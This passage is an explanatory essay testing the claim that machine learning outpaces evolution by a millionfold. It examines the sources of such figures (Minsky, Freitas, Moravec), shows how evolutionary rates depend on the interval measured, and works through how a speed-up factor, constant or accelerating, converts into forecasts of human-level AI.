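# Is machine learning a million times faster than evolution, and what would that say about when human-level AI arrives?

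## What does it mean to say that machine learning searches faster than evolution?

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Evolution has produced intelligence of that level once, and it took more than half a billion years to get from the first worms with nervous systems to the human brain. Since about 1970, some computer scientists and futurists have held that engineers or machines improve intelligence far faster than evolution did, often by a factor of a million or ten million. If they are right, dividing evolution's half a billion years by that factor seems to give the time needed to build human-level AI.

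The comparison treats both evolution and machine learning as search. Search here means trying out candidate designs and keeping the better ones, whether by selection, calculation or an engineer's judgement. It doesn't require a searcher or a goal.

### Natural selection

Darwin illustrated natural selection with a population of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster and catch more prey, so they leave more pups, which tend to have long legs too. Over many generations, long legs become common. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains, many rounds of this process, acting on different traits, can turn a patch of light-sensitive skin into an eye. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced the argument to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect.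 In terms of search, each wolf is a candidate, and breeding keeps the better ones.

Inheritance makes search much faster because it lets small gains accumulate. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates this with an example adapted from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each with the letters A to Z, and one correct phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second, starting afresh each time, faces 26^23 combinations and should expect to wait about 10^25 years. Someone who leaves each wheel alone once it shows the right letter needs at most 23 × 26 = 598 seconds, or about ten minutes. Arthur notes that evolution, unlike the lock, has no correct answer. The model is only about how long it takes to build something complicated from small accidental improvements.

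Natural selection is still slow by most standards. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives the textbook approximation for how long a useful gene takes to spread through a whole population: 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size and s is the gene's advantage. A gene that gives its bearers 3% more children than everyone else needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or some 19,000 years with human generations of 25 years. That estimate applies only if the gene spreads, and a new mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of doing so before it dies out by accident.

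### Training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Suppose it has to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The parameters start out more or less random, and so do the answers. Training then repeats a short cycle. The program draws a batch of labelled photographs at random and runs them through the network. It scores the answers against the labels, which gives a single number for the error, known as the loss. Next it calculates, for every parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. Finally it moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. One such update is a training step, and the whole procedure is gradient descent. Arthur writes the update as

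s → s − η∇L

where s stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move. If the slope for some parameter is 3 and the learning rate is 0.01, the parameter goes down by 0.03.

Gradient descent resembles natural selection up to a point. Buckman notes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under certain assumptions, the average change in a trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness, and *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites work that fits both processes into one general equation. But selection finds the direction of improvement through which variants survive, while gradient descent calculates it for all the parameters at once. Arthur counts gradient descent as a relative of natural selection but concedes that its variation is biased towards improvement, which makes it closer to selective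 breeding than to natural selection. We also can't infer how fast either process runs from the fact that they share an equation.

The computation used in training is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, performs a total of 10^21 FLOP. Because these totals are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

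### The researchers' search

Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network, but people have to choose the network's architecture (how its parts connect), the data and the training method. Researchers search for better ideas about all of these by trying out changes, keeping the ones that help and building on them. Testing an idea often means training a network, so researchers need computation for experiments as well as time to think, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The AI company Anthropic has called the successful ideas "compute multipliers", because they get more capability out of the same amount of computation.

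Unlike natural selection, people can plan ahead as they search. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The programmer can make one part because another part, not yet written, will need it. In natural selection, if gene B helps only in the presence of gene A, then B gives almost no advantage until A has become common, which may take a thousand generations. Only then can B begin its own slow spread.

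In both biology and AI, an outer search finds a learning system, which then does its own inner learning. Evolution was the outer search that found the human brain, and a child learning to talk is doing inner learning. Inner learning is much faster. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope conservatively assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which is more than a billion updates in twenty years. Natural selection gets roughly one generation in that time.

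Writers disagree about where gradient descent belongs in this scheme. If researchers are the counterpart of evolution, then training a network is the counterpart of a childhood. Buckman instead likens training to evolution, which makes in-context learning the counterpart of human learning. In in-context learning, a finished language model picks up a task from the text it is given while its parameters stay the same. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, similarly describes a program that learns to play Pac-Man as having an outer algorithm, the training procedure, and an inner one, the trained player that looks at the screen and chooses moves. The choice of analogy matters for claims about speed, because evidence that gradient descent is faster than evolution is not evidence that it is faster than a child, or vice versa.

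### Four things that "a million times faster" has meant

The phrase usually refers to progress per calendar year. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, uses the term "Directed Evolution" for engineers designing, building and testing one machine after another. Freitas guessed that this goes ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster than natural evolution, reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had put it at up to a million, and allowed one to ten million for machines that help to design their successors. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, also arrived at ten million. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave a lower figure, writing that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. In a popular version of the claim, reported by Taylor (2023) in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, the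 historian Yuval Noah Harari told a London audience that today's AI is an amoeba that could become a T. rex within 10 or 20 years. The numerical estimates span about four orders of magnitude, from Vinge's thousands to Moravec's ten million.

Others have in mind the efficiency of the search, that is, how few candidates or how little computation it needs for a given result. This is Buckman's point in calling the direct calculation of gradients "vastly more efficient" than natural selection as a way of finding the same update. The connection with calendar speed is simple enough:

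improvement per year = candidates tested per year × improvement per candidate

Either term on the right can be large while the other is small. If a machine spins the combination lock a million times a second but starts afresh each time, the expected wait falls from 10^25 years to 10^19, which is still far too long. The person who spins once a second but keeps the correct letters finishes in ten minutes. Conversely, a researcher whose ideas are all good will still make slow progress if each test takes three months.

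A third use of the phrase concerns how fast a machine would think once built. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in sequence to match one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, and the page suggests that physics may permit millions or billions. That may be right, but the speed of a finished machine doesn't indicate how long it takes to invent. A very fast thinker could speed up later research, but using that speedup to forecast the first human-level AI would mean assuming that something like it already existed.

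Lastly, there is a millionfold gap in speed between brains and computers, with brains ahead. Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the work of the human retina. Scaling that up to a 1,500-gram brain gave almost 100 million MIPS, and personal computers in 1999 were "a millionfold too weak" for that. Moravec called the extrapolation risky and expected the gap to close in two or three decades. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec had also put the gap at a million and thought ten years might be enough to close it. Computers became far more powerful between the two estimates, so Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had presumably grown too. The article of 2000 also contains the ten-million-fold rate of progress, which a hasty reader could easily confuse with the millionfold gap.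 The gap is how much more powerful hardware still had to become, and it has no bearing on how quickly anyone finds better designs.

Only progress per year and efficiency of search concern the speed of the search itself, and only these two matter for the argument about timelines.

### The argument

Evolution took T years to produce human-level intelligence. Machines, or the people who build them, improve R times faster than evolution did. Human-level AI will therefore take T/R years.

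The arithmetic is correct, but its two inputs are much less certain than they look. First, it is unclear whether R measures a single thing. Moravec's ten million compares the growth of computer memory with the growth of nervous systems. Freitas's lower range rests partly on the raw power of machines. A figure for gradient descent would compare how much computation it takes to find an update. None of these directly measures progress in intelligence, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to agree.

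T may also be the wrong timescale. We could count from the first cells, the first nervous systems or the first apes, and the answers differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Throughout that time, selection favored whatever led to more offspring, which was often a better immune system or a thicker coat rather than greater intelligence. People also owe some of their abilities to culture, which, as Pope stresses, passes on some of what each generation has learned without any genetic change.

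The formula also needs R to stay constant. Moravec thought a steady engineering effort could keep producing exponential gains, much as nature had run its experiments at a roughly steady rate. Freitas expected the pace to pick up once machines helped design themselves, and some evidence now supports him. According to Cotra's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), capabilities at the company advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI's own contribution to the research is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually close access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubling is small compared with a factor of a million, but if the doublings continue, dividing T by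 a fixed R will give too late a date, even if both numbers were right to begin with.

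## Where do the figures of a million or ten million come from?

Most of these figures come from a short calculation. The author picks something that has grown both in living things and in machines, such as the size of brains and of computer memories. That growth took evolution hundreds of millions of years and took engineers decades. Dividing the first time by the second gives R, the speed-up factor in the argument above. The division is easy to check, but the choice of what to measure is harder to defend and can change the answer by several orders of magnitude.

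### Muscles, horses and memory

Minsky's million is the oldest of these figures. Freitas cites *As Man Becomes Machine*, a 1971 book by the science writer David Rorvik, as his source, so he was quoting Minsky second-hand. The quotation includes no calculation. Minsky's reason is that intelligent designers "can combine separate improvements directly", while nature has to wait for a lucky recombination of genes. If two useful mutations arise in two different wolves, they come together only when descendants of both wolves mate and a pup inherits both mutations. An engineer who sees two good ideas in two machines can put both into the next one. That is a good reason to expect engineers to be faster, but it gives no grounds for choosing a million over a thousand or a billion.

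Freitas used two examples to estimate that human engineers are ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster than evolution. One is physical power. In a thousand years people went from axes and shovels to moon rockets and 95-ton earthmovers, which Freitas counts as a gain of four to six orders of magnitude over bare muscle. Freitas compares this with the 10 to 100 million years that giant dinosaurs took to evolve from weaker ancestors. Dividing that time by a thousand years gives the range. The comparison is loose, because no dinosaur was nearly as powerful as a moon rocket. Physical power also has little to do with intelligence.

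The other example is a miniature horse that breeders took 300 years to produce. It looks remarkably like Eohippus, the small ancestor of all horses. Evolution had taken 30 million years to get from Eohippus to the modern horse, so the breeders went 100,000 times faster, though in the opposite direction. Freitas calls this a "partial unraveling". It was only partial because the breeders made a modern horse smaller but left it with hooves, where Eohippus had several toes on each foot.

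For machines that help to design their successors, Freitas bases his range of one million to ten million on the growth of computer memory. In about a century, the total memory of the world's computing machines rose from a few thousand bits to about ten trillion, a ten-billionfold increase. Brains took on the order of a billion years to grow by a similar factor, from primitive animals to humans, and a billion years divided by a hundred years is ten million. The comparison seems to set all the world's machines against a single brain. It also has little to do with machines designing machines. People designed nearly all the computers of that century, so this range, like his other one, describes human engineering. The two ranges differ by a factor of about a hundred because one is based on computing power and the other on memory.

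### Moravec's two routes to ten million

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, compared the time between milestones in evolution and in technology. About 300 million years passed between the first neurons and the first worms, between those worms and "dumb vertebrates", and between those vertebrates and us. Electronic switching arrived by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and, in Moravec's judgement, semi-intelligent machines by 1980. Dividing 300 million years by 30 years gives a ratio of ten million, which Moravec used to predict truly smart machines by 2010.

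Moravec's 2000 article replaced the milestones with numbers. It paired the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian, the period when most animal groups first appear in the fossil record, with the memory of common large computers since 1940, at one bit per neuron. The last column of this table checks the result by dividing the evolutionary time between each row and the one above by the calendar time.

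| Animals | Neurons | Million years ago | Bits of computer memory | Year | Speed-up factor since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals | a few hundred | 570 | a few hundred | 1940 | |
| Earliest vertebrates | 100,000 | 470 | 100,000 | 1955 | 6.7 million |
| Early amphibians | a few million | 370 | millions | 1965 | 10 million |
| Small mammals | several hundred million | 220 | 100 million | 1985 | 7.5 million |
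| Early primates | several billion | 65 | several billion | 1995 | 15.5 million |
| Apes | 20 billion | 30 | tens of billions | 2000 | 7 million |
| Humans | 100 billion | 0 | 100 billion | 2005 (forecast) | 6 million |

Over the whole range, evolution took 570 million years and machines took 65, a ratio of 8.8 million. A straight line fitted through all seven pairs gives 9.2 million, so Moravec's "ten million times" is a fair rounding.

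The data are less tidy than the table suggests. By Moravec's own account, some dinosaurs had brains of several billion neurons while mammals were still small, so a strict list of the largest nervous systems would reach that size well before the primates. The list would not end with humans either, since the 1978 essay noted that elephants have brains about five times the size of ours and that sperm whales have the largest of all. Moravec also changed the evolutionary dates in the later publication, which puts only 100 million years between worms and vertebrates and 470 million between vertebrates and us. With those dates, the earlier scheme of 30-year steps would have given factors of about 3 million and 16 million. The original and revised dates both give an average near ten million, but the agreement between the two routes is weaker support than it first appears.

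As Moravec noted, the rate of one bit per neuron is arbitrary and doesn't affect the slope, but it does affect when a computer counts as the equal of a human brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) had instead counted synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has about 100 trillion of them, and at one byte each they come to 800 trillion bits, which is 8,000 times the human mark in the table. Computer memory would have to double another 13 times to reach this higher mark.

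### Bigger is not the same as smarter

The same 1998 article shows that passing the human mark of 100 billion bits meant little. The largest supercomputers of that year could have a trillion bytes of memory, or 8 trillion bits, which is 80 times the mark, but none of them could hold a conversation or tidy a kitchen. Today a laptop with 16 gigabytes also passes the mark, and it would do so even if AI had made no progress.

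Moravec's 2000 article contains evidence of the same gap. It found that personal computers that year matched apes in memory. But when it compared robots with animals by abilities and processing power, the best robots, which could map a room in three dimensions and find their way through it, were only comparable to guppies.

A speed-up factor based on the robots would also look quite different. Moravec likened the light-seeking robots of 1950 to bacteria, and the first computer-controlled robots of about 1970 to the first animals with nervous systems, 550 million years ago. Since the earliest cells are more than three billion years old, robots covered well over two billion years of evolution in two decades, more than a hundred million times evolution's speed. Over the next thirty years they reached only the level of a small fish. If we date that to the first vertebrates, 470 million years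 ago, the factor drops to about 3 million. The comparisons with animals are impressions, so neither number deserves much weight, but both are at least based on what the machines could do.

The speed-up factor also depends on which computers are measured. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, according to Moravec's 1998 article, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about one million instructions per second. A forecaster who measured those machines would have found no growth for thirty years, and so a speed-up factor of zero.

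The ratio is just as sensitive to the choice of biological measure. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, looked at genomes rather than brains. They counted only functional, non-repeating DNA, because total DNA length is a poor guide to complexity: some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than humans do. On this measure, the complexity of the leading forms of life doubled about every 376 million years. They compared this with an 18-month doubling time for computers but did not calculate the ratio, which is about 250 million.

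That is nearly thirty times Moravec's figure, mostly because it is based on genomes rather than brains. The nervous systems in Moravec's table doubled about every 20 million years, much faster than the genomes that built them. Sharov and Gordon also estimate that human "functional complexity" doubles about every 20 years once it includes language, books, computers and the internet. Dividing the same 376 million years by 20 years gives a factor of about 19 million, so their work supports two speed-up factors more than an order of magnitude apart.

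Sharov and Gordon's paper is better known for extending the trend in genome size backwards. The trend reaches a genome of a single letter 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth, and they conclude that life began somewhere else. Most readers will find it easier to believe that genomes did not always grow at the same rate, and that possibility also casts doubt on extending such a trend forwards.

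### One unit for both sides

Comparing neurons with bits invites arguments about exchange rates. Biologists have a unit that avoids some of them. In 1949 J. B. S. Haldane proposed measuring evolution in darwins, as Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, recounts. The formula is

rate in darwins = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes of some trait at the start and the end, ln is the natural logarithm and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. A trait that grows or shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a million years has changed at a rate of one darwin. The logarithms turn every change into a proportion, so the same scale works for a mouse's leg and an elephant's tusk, and for a clay pot as well. Haldane found that fossil horses had evolved at about 0.04 darwins, or roughly 4% per million years.

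If Moravec's "a few hundred" means 300, the largest nervous systems in his data grew at 0.034 darwins, close to the rate for Haldane's horses, and computer memories grew at about 300,000 darwins. The ratio is still 8.8 million, because changing units doesn't affect it, but using darwins lets us compare both rates with thousands of others.

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, used them to test whether human technology changes faster than animals do. Perreault compared 573 rates of change in artifacts, mostly from North American archaeology, with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals, leaving out laboratory animals and populations that people had disturbed. The artifact measurements included the lengths of arrowheads, the thickness of pots, the bores of clay pipes and the depth of houses dug into the ground. The artifact rates averaged 4,709 darwins and the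 animal rates 3,187.

Those averages mix changes over a few months with changes over millions of years, and rates fall steeply as the interval gets longer. So Perreault fitted a line to each group that shows the typical rate for any interval, and compared the lines.

| Interval | Animals (darwins) | Artifacts (darwins) | Artifacts ÷ animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1 |
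| One year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 60.85 | 348.5 | 5.7 |

Over a thousand years, a typical animal trait changes by about 6% and a typical artifact by about 42%. Technology's lead grows over longer periods, but even if we extend both lines to a million years, far beyond most of the archaeological evidence, technology changes only about 22 times as fast.

This doesn't refute the larger figures, because the potters and arrowhead makers in the sample mostly weren't trying to make pots thicker or arrowheads longer every year, while computer engineers were trying to enlarge memories. Perreault mentions that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. But the study does show that human technology has no general millionfold advantage over biology. Such a factor appears for a few products that people worked very hard to improve, when progress is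 measured by the quantity they were improving.

### Why evolution looks slower the longer anyone watches

A rate in darwins means very little unless we know how long it lasted. The fastest animal in Perreault's sample changed at 298,000 darwins, almost exactly the rate of Moravec's computer memories. At that rate, a body part grows by about 2.5% in a month, which may be the effect of one good season. The computer memories grew at that rate for 65 years, which multiplied them more than 300 million times.

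Biologists have known about this interval effect for decades, and Gingerich explains it with three imaginary lineages. Each changes by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals in a population differ) per generation. The first always changes in the same direction, so its measured rate is the same over two generations as over sixty-four. The second alternates between growing and shrinking, so it stays close to where it began, and its measured rate is inversely proportional to the interval. The third grows or shrinks at random. Its distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time, so its measured rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the interval.

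The measured rate is proportional to 1/Iᵐ, where I is the interval over which change is measured. The exponent m is 0 for steady change, 0.5 for random change and 1 for constant reversal. Gingerich estimated m at 1.02 for fossils and 1.05 for a large collection of field and laboratory studies, so most lineages behave as though they constantly reverse direction.

When selection pushes consistently in one direction, the measured rate of evolution barely depends on the length of time over which it is measured. The geneticist Douglas Falconer bred six lines of mice for large size over 23 generations. Their size increased by about 0.11 standard deviations per generation, and Gingerich found nearly the same rate however many generations he measured it over.

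So natural selection can be quick, and fossils mostly record the net result of much back-and-forth change. Gingerich illustrates this with mammal sizes. The smallest shrew weighs about 3 grams and the blue whale about 100 tonnes, a gap of some 100 standard deviations. Lineages that took random steps of a tenth of a standard deviation would spread across that range in about 65,000 generations. Mammals have had roughly ten million generations since the dinosaurs died out, so they could have filled the range in less than 1% of that time, with no room to spread further afterward. On this account, the long-run average reflects the limits on mammal size more than the speed of selection.

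### Reversals or measurement error?

A recent study offers a less flattering explanation. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that the interval effect is largely a statistical artifact. Every measurement contains some error, because rulers slip and a handful of specimens may not represent a species. What researchers calculate is therefore

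measured rate = |true change + error| / time

The error doesn't grow with the time between specimens, so dividing it by a short interval makes it look like rapid evolution. A 2% error comes out as about 20,000 darwins over one year, but 0.02 darwins over a million years.

O'Meara and Beaulieu examined five sets of data, covering genetic change, body size (twice), the formation of new species and extinction. In all five, rates were lower over longer intervals. They then shuffled the data, assigning each measured amount of change to an interval at random. This should have destroyed the pattern if it reflected something real about time, but the pattern barely changed. In the largest set, with 5,886 observations of body size, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation, and curves fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average.

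This is strong evidence that the amount of change in these data has little to do with the time that passed, but weaker evidence that error is the reason. A lineage that keeps reversing direction, as in Gingerich's account, also shows about the same net change over a short interval as over a long one, and shuffling would leave that pattern intact too. Error and real reversals probably both contribute. The body-size measurements show wide scatter over the same interval, but O'Meara and Beaulieu acknowledge that they can't tell how much of it is error and how much is real variation.

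The dispute affects how we read Perreault's results. A typical animal change over one year was about 1.5%, small enough that much of it could be error. Errors in both sets of data may partly explain why animals and artifacts changed by similar amounts over short periods. The difference over a thousand years, 42% against 6%, is harder to attribute to error.

Both explanations, however, lead to the same warning about speed-up factors. *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* states without qualification that biologists cannot compare rates of change across different time intervals, and the million and ten-million figures all come from such comparisons.

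### Decades against hundreds of millions of years

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose two processes run at the same speed, and we watch one for 65 years and the other for 570 million years. If both change steadily, they will look equally fast. If both wander at random, the one we watched for 65 years will seem about 3,000 times faster. If both keep turning back, it will seem 8.8 million times faster, which is Moravec's whole factor without any real difference in speed.

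Freitas's horses illustrate this. If we assume that breeders halved the height of a horse in 300 years, the rate was about 2,300 darwins. That is 58,000 times Haldane's 0.04 for fossil horses, and not far from Freitas's factor of 100,000. But Haldane's rate covers intervals of 5 to 14 million years. Over 300 years, Perreault's line for animals gives a typical rate of about 160 darwins, and the breeders' rate is only about 15 times that. Even if half of the 160 is measurement error, the factor is about 30. Nearly all of the factor of 58,000 therefore comes from comparing a rate over three centuries with rates over millions of years.

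Moravec's ten million holds up better. The largest nervous systems grew in every row of the table, so the exponent m should be nearer 0 than 1. Figures from Moravec's 1978 essay allow a rough check. In that essay, humans and chimpanzees split ten million years ago, and chimpanzees have brains a third the size of ours. If our common ancestor had a brain like a chimpanzee's, the human line grew at about 0.11 darwins. That is three times the average since the Cambrian, and using it would lower Moravec's factor from 8.8 million to a little under 3 million. However, the human line is not a random choice, since we picked it because its brain grew so much.

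Computer memory has therefore still grown millions of times faster than the largest brains did. But engineers were trying to build larger memories, while natural selection was mostly rewarding things other than brain size. Falconer's mice suggest that steady selection for one trait can change it much faster than the average rate in the fossil record. We can't determine from fossils or memory chips how fast selection could have changed brain size if nothing else had mattered.

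## How does a speed-up factor become a number of years?

To turn a speed-up factor into a date, we have to decide how long evolution took, which depends on the starting point we choose. In the table, we divide three possible durations by each of four factors: 100,000, the top of Freitas's range for human engineers; Minsky's million; Moravec's ten million; and the 250 million that follows from Sharov and Gordon's genome data.

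| Evolution's clock starts with | Years ago | 100,000 times faster | 1 million | 10 million | 250 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First life | 3.8 billion | 38,000 years | 3,800 years | 380 years | 15 years |
| First nervous systems | 600 million | 6,000 years | 600 years | 60 years | 2.4 years |
| Split from chimpanzees | 6.5 million | 65 years | 6.5 years | 8 months | 9.5 days |

The answers range from nine and a half days to 38,000 years. The starting points differ by a factor of nearly 600 and the speed-up factors by 2,500. The formula divides the starting point by the speed-up factor, so these two differences multiply, making the longest answer about 1.5 million times the shortest.

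Smaller errors combine in the same way. Suppose T is 600 million years, give or take a factor of 3, and R is one million, give or take a factor of 10. The central estimate is 600 years, but the answer could be anywhere from 20 to 18,000. If the two errors are independent, they probably won't both be at their worst, and a fairer range is 47 to 7,700 years, which is still far too wide to plan around.

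### When did evolution's work begin?

The case for starting with the first life is that evolution had to find everything, including cells, a genetic code and multicellular bodies. These early discoveries also made later ones quicker. According to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), once a core process has evolved, small genetic changes can reuse it and combine it with others, so complexity grows at an accelerating rate. On that view, the slow early eons were part of the time it took to evolve a brain. But engineers began with metals, electricity and mathematics, and didn't have to invent metabolism before they could build a computer. If we count all of life's preparation for the brain, we should also count the whole history of toolmaking as preparation for machine learning.

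Starting with the first nervous systems is more natural, since nerves and computers both process information, and this is roughly where Moravec's comparison begins. But for most of those 600 million years, selection acted on traits other than intelligence. The pace was also uneven, and if evolution sped up along the way, an average rate over the whole period is too high for the early part and too low for the end.

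The split from chimpanzees is a useful starting point because language, mathematics and most of what people want from human-level AI seem to have appeared since then. But our common ancestor with chimpanzees could already see, climb, remember and learn from others, so the last row of the table covers only the step from an ape's abilities to ours. That row can be read as a forecast from today only if today's machines already match that ancestor's abilities.

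A speed-up factor should also be applied only to the period over which it was measured. Moravec's factor of ten million is an average since the Cambrian, so it fits the middle row and gives 60 years. The factor of 250 million comes from a trend in genomes since life began, so it fits the top row and gives 15 years. The result of nine and a half days comes from applying that trend to the last 0.2% of life's history, which makes little sense.

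### When did the machines start?

To turn a number of years into a date, we have to add it to a starting year. We could start from 1940, when the first electromechanical computers appeared, or from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name. We could also start from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and drew much of the field to deep learning.

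With a factor of one million and the middle row of the table, the dates are 2540, 2556 and 2612, so the choice hardly matters. With a factor of ten million, they are 2000, 2016 and 2072. The first two have passed without human-level AI, so at least one input behind them was wrong.

Ideally, we would start counting the years of evolution and of computing from the same level of ability. Moravec's 2000 article offers two ways to match them. It pairs the earliest animals that had nervous systems with the computers of 1940 when it compares memory, and with the machines of about 1970 when it compares robots. Counting 60 years from 1970 gives 2030, which is close to many current forecasts, but this does little to support the method because nobody could have known in advance which starting date to choose.

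The deeper difficulty is that machines have not acquired abilities in the order evolution did. In the 1998 article, Moravec pictured human competence as a landscape and computer power as a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memorization lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Animals were walking, hunting and living in groups long before humans did arithmetic. IBM's Deep Blue, by contrast, beat the world chess champion in 1997, when robots still had trouble finding their way around an office. There was no year when the overall abilities of machines matched those of a worm or a chimpanzee, so there is no obvious year to start counting from.

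### If the factor grows

The calculation so far treats R as constant, but Freitas expected it to rise once machines took over designing machines. Moravec also warned against steady extrapolation. Many veteran researchers had watched computers take half a century to match insects and concluded that human-level machines were a few centuries away. Moravec replied that AI research had "marked time" for thirty of those years because its computers had not improved.

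Suppose the factor starts at R and doubles every d years. The time needed is then

t = d · log₂(1 + T · ln 2 / (R · d))

where log₂ counts doublings and ln 2 is about 0.69. To see where this comes from, measure progress in evolution-years, meaning the change that evolution achieved in an average year. With R at one million and d at two years, machines cover about 2.9 million evolution-years in their first two calendar years, 5.8 million in the next two, 11.5 million in the two after that, and so on. After t years the running total is

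(R · d / ln 2) · (2^(t/d) − 1)

Setting this equal to T and solving for t gives the formula. The total reaches 600 million after 15 years, whereas a constant factor would have needed 600 years. Half of that total accumulates in the last two years.

The next table does the same for other values, with T at 600 million years throughout.

| Speed-up factor at the start | Constant | Doubling every 20 years | Every 10 years | Every 2 years |
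|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6,000 years | 154 years | 87 years | 22 years |
| 1 million | 600 years | 89 years | 54 years | 15 years |
| 10 million | 60 years | 32 years | 24 years | 9 years |

Acceleration makes the forecast much less sensitive to errors in T and R. If R is really 100,000 rather than a million, the forecast date is wrong by 5,400 years when the speed-up factor is constant, but by only 7 years when it doubles every two years. The forecast then depends mainly on d, and evolution provides no evidence about d.

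Estimating d from the growth of computer hardware risks double counting, because the speed-up factor already includes that growth. Computer memory doubled every two or three years throughout Moravec's comparison, but the factor stayed near ten million because the largest nervous systems were growing exponentially too. For the factor to double, the hardware's doubling time has to halve. According to Moravec, that happened once. Computers doubled in capacity every two years until about 1980 and every twelve months by the late 1990s, which suggests a d of about twenty years.

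Measurements of AI itself suggest something different. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, rates models on an index of general capability. The top score rose by 6 points a year among models without a separate reasoning stage. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace more than doubled, but it did so in one step and has been steady since. By Cotra's account, however, the pace at Anthropic doubled within a year. If d could be anything from 1 to 20 years, a starting factor of one million gives a range of 9 to 89 years.

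The doublings also might not continue. The 15-year answer requires the factor to grow about 210-fold. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that automation speeds up research by at most 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks that AI does. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a job that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. With 90% of tasks automated, research goes at most ten times faster. For automation alone to produce a 210-fold gain, people would have to be doing no more than about half a percent of the tasks.

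Increasing research effort also speeds up progress less than proportionally. In a simple model from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a thousandfold increase in AI research effort produces somewhat more than a century of technological progress in a decade. That is roughly a tenfold gain in speed, so using a thousand in the formula would give an answer that is wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

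Some recent forecasts also divide a number of years by a speed-up factor, but they start from human research time instead of evolution. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI automates AI research, estimates how long people would take to reach each milestone without AI's help, then divides by a multiplier for how much AI speeds them up. People would probably take about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. A multiplier of 5 cuts that to about ten months, or less if the multiplier rises along the way. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* adds up the steps to superintelligence and gets well over a century of unaided work, with multipliers that rise from barely above 1 to 5, 25, 250 and finally 2,000.

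These inputs are guesses too, and the result depends heavily on the multipliers. But both multipliers compare the progress people make in AI research with and without AI's help. Researchers can at least test such a multiplier by timing people who work both ways, which nobody can do for evolution.

### Where the forecast really comes from

Converting Moravec's speed-up factor back into years only repeats the date he already expected. The factor of 8.8 million is evolution's 570 million years divided by computer memory's 65 years, so dividing 570 million years by the factor gives 65 years again. Adding 65 years to 1940 gives 2005, the year by which Moravec expected 100 billion bits of memory to be standard. The result looks like a forecast of human-level AI only because 100 billion bits is counted as the human level.

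After the 1978 essay, Moravec didn't rely on the ratio for that purpose either. In his 1998 and 2000 articles, he instead considered when affordable machines would have the computing power of a human brain. In 1998 his answer was the 2020s, about two decades later than the ratio implies.

A better measure than memory wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose someone had a scale of intelligence that ran from the first nervous systems to humans, and that machines had covered a fraction p of it in s years. Evolution covered the whole scale in T years. Then

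R = (p/s) ÷ (1/T) = pT/s, and so T/R = s/p

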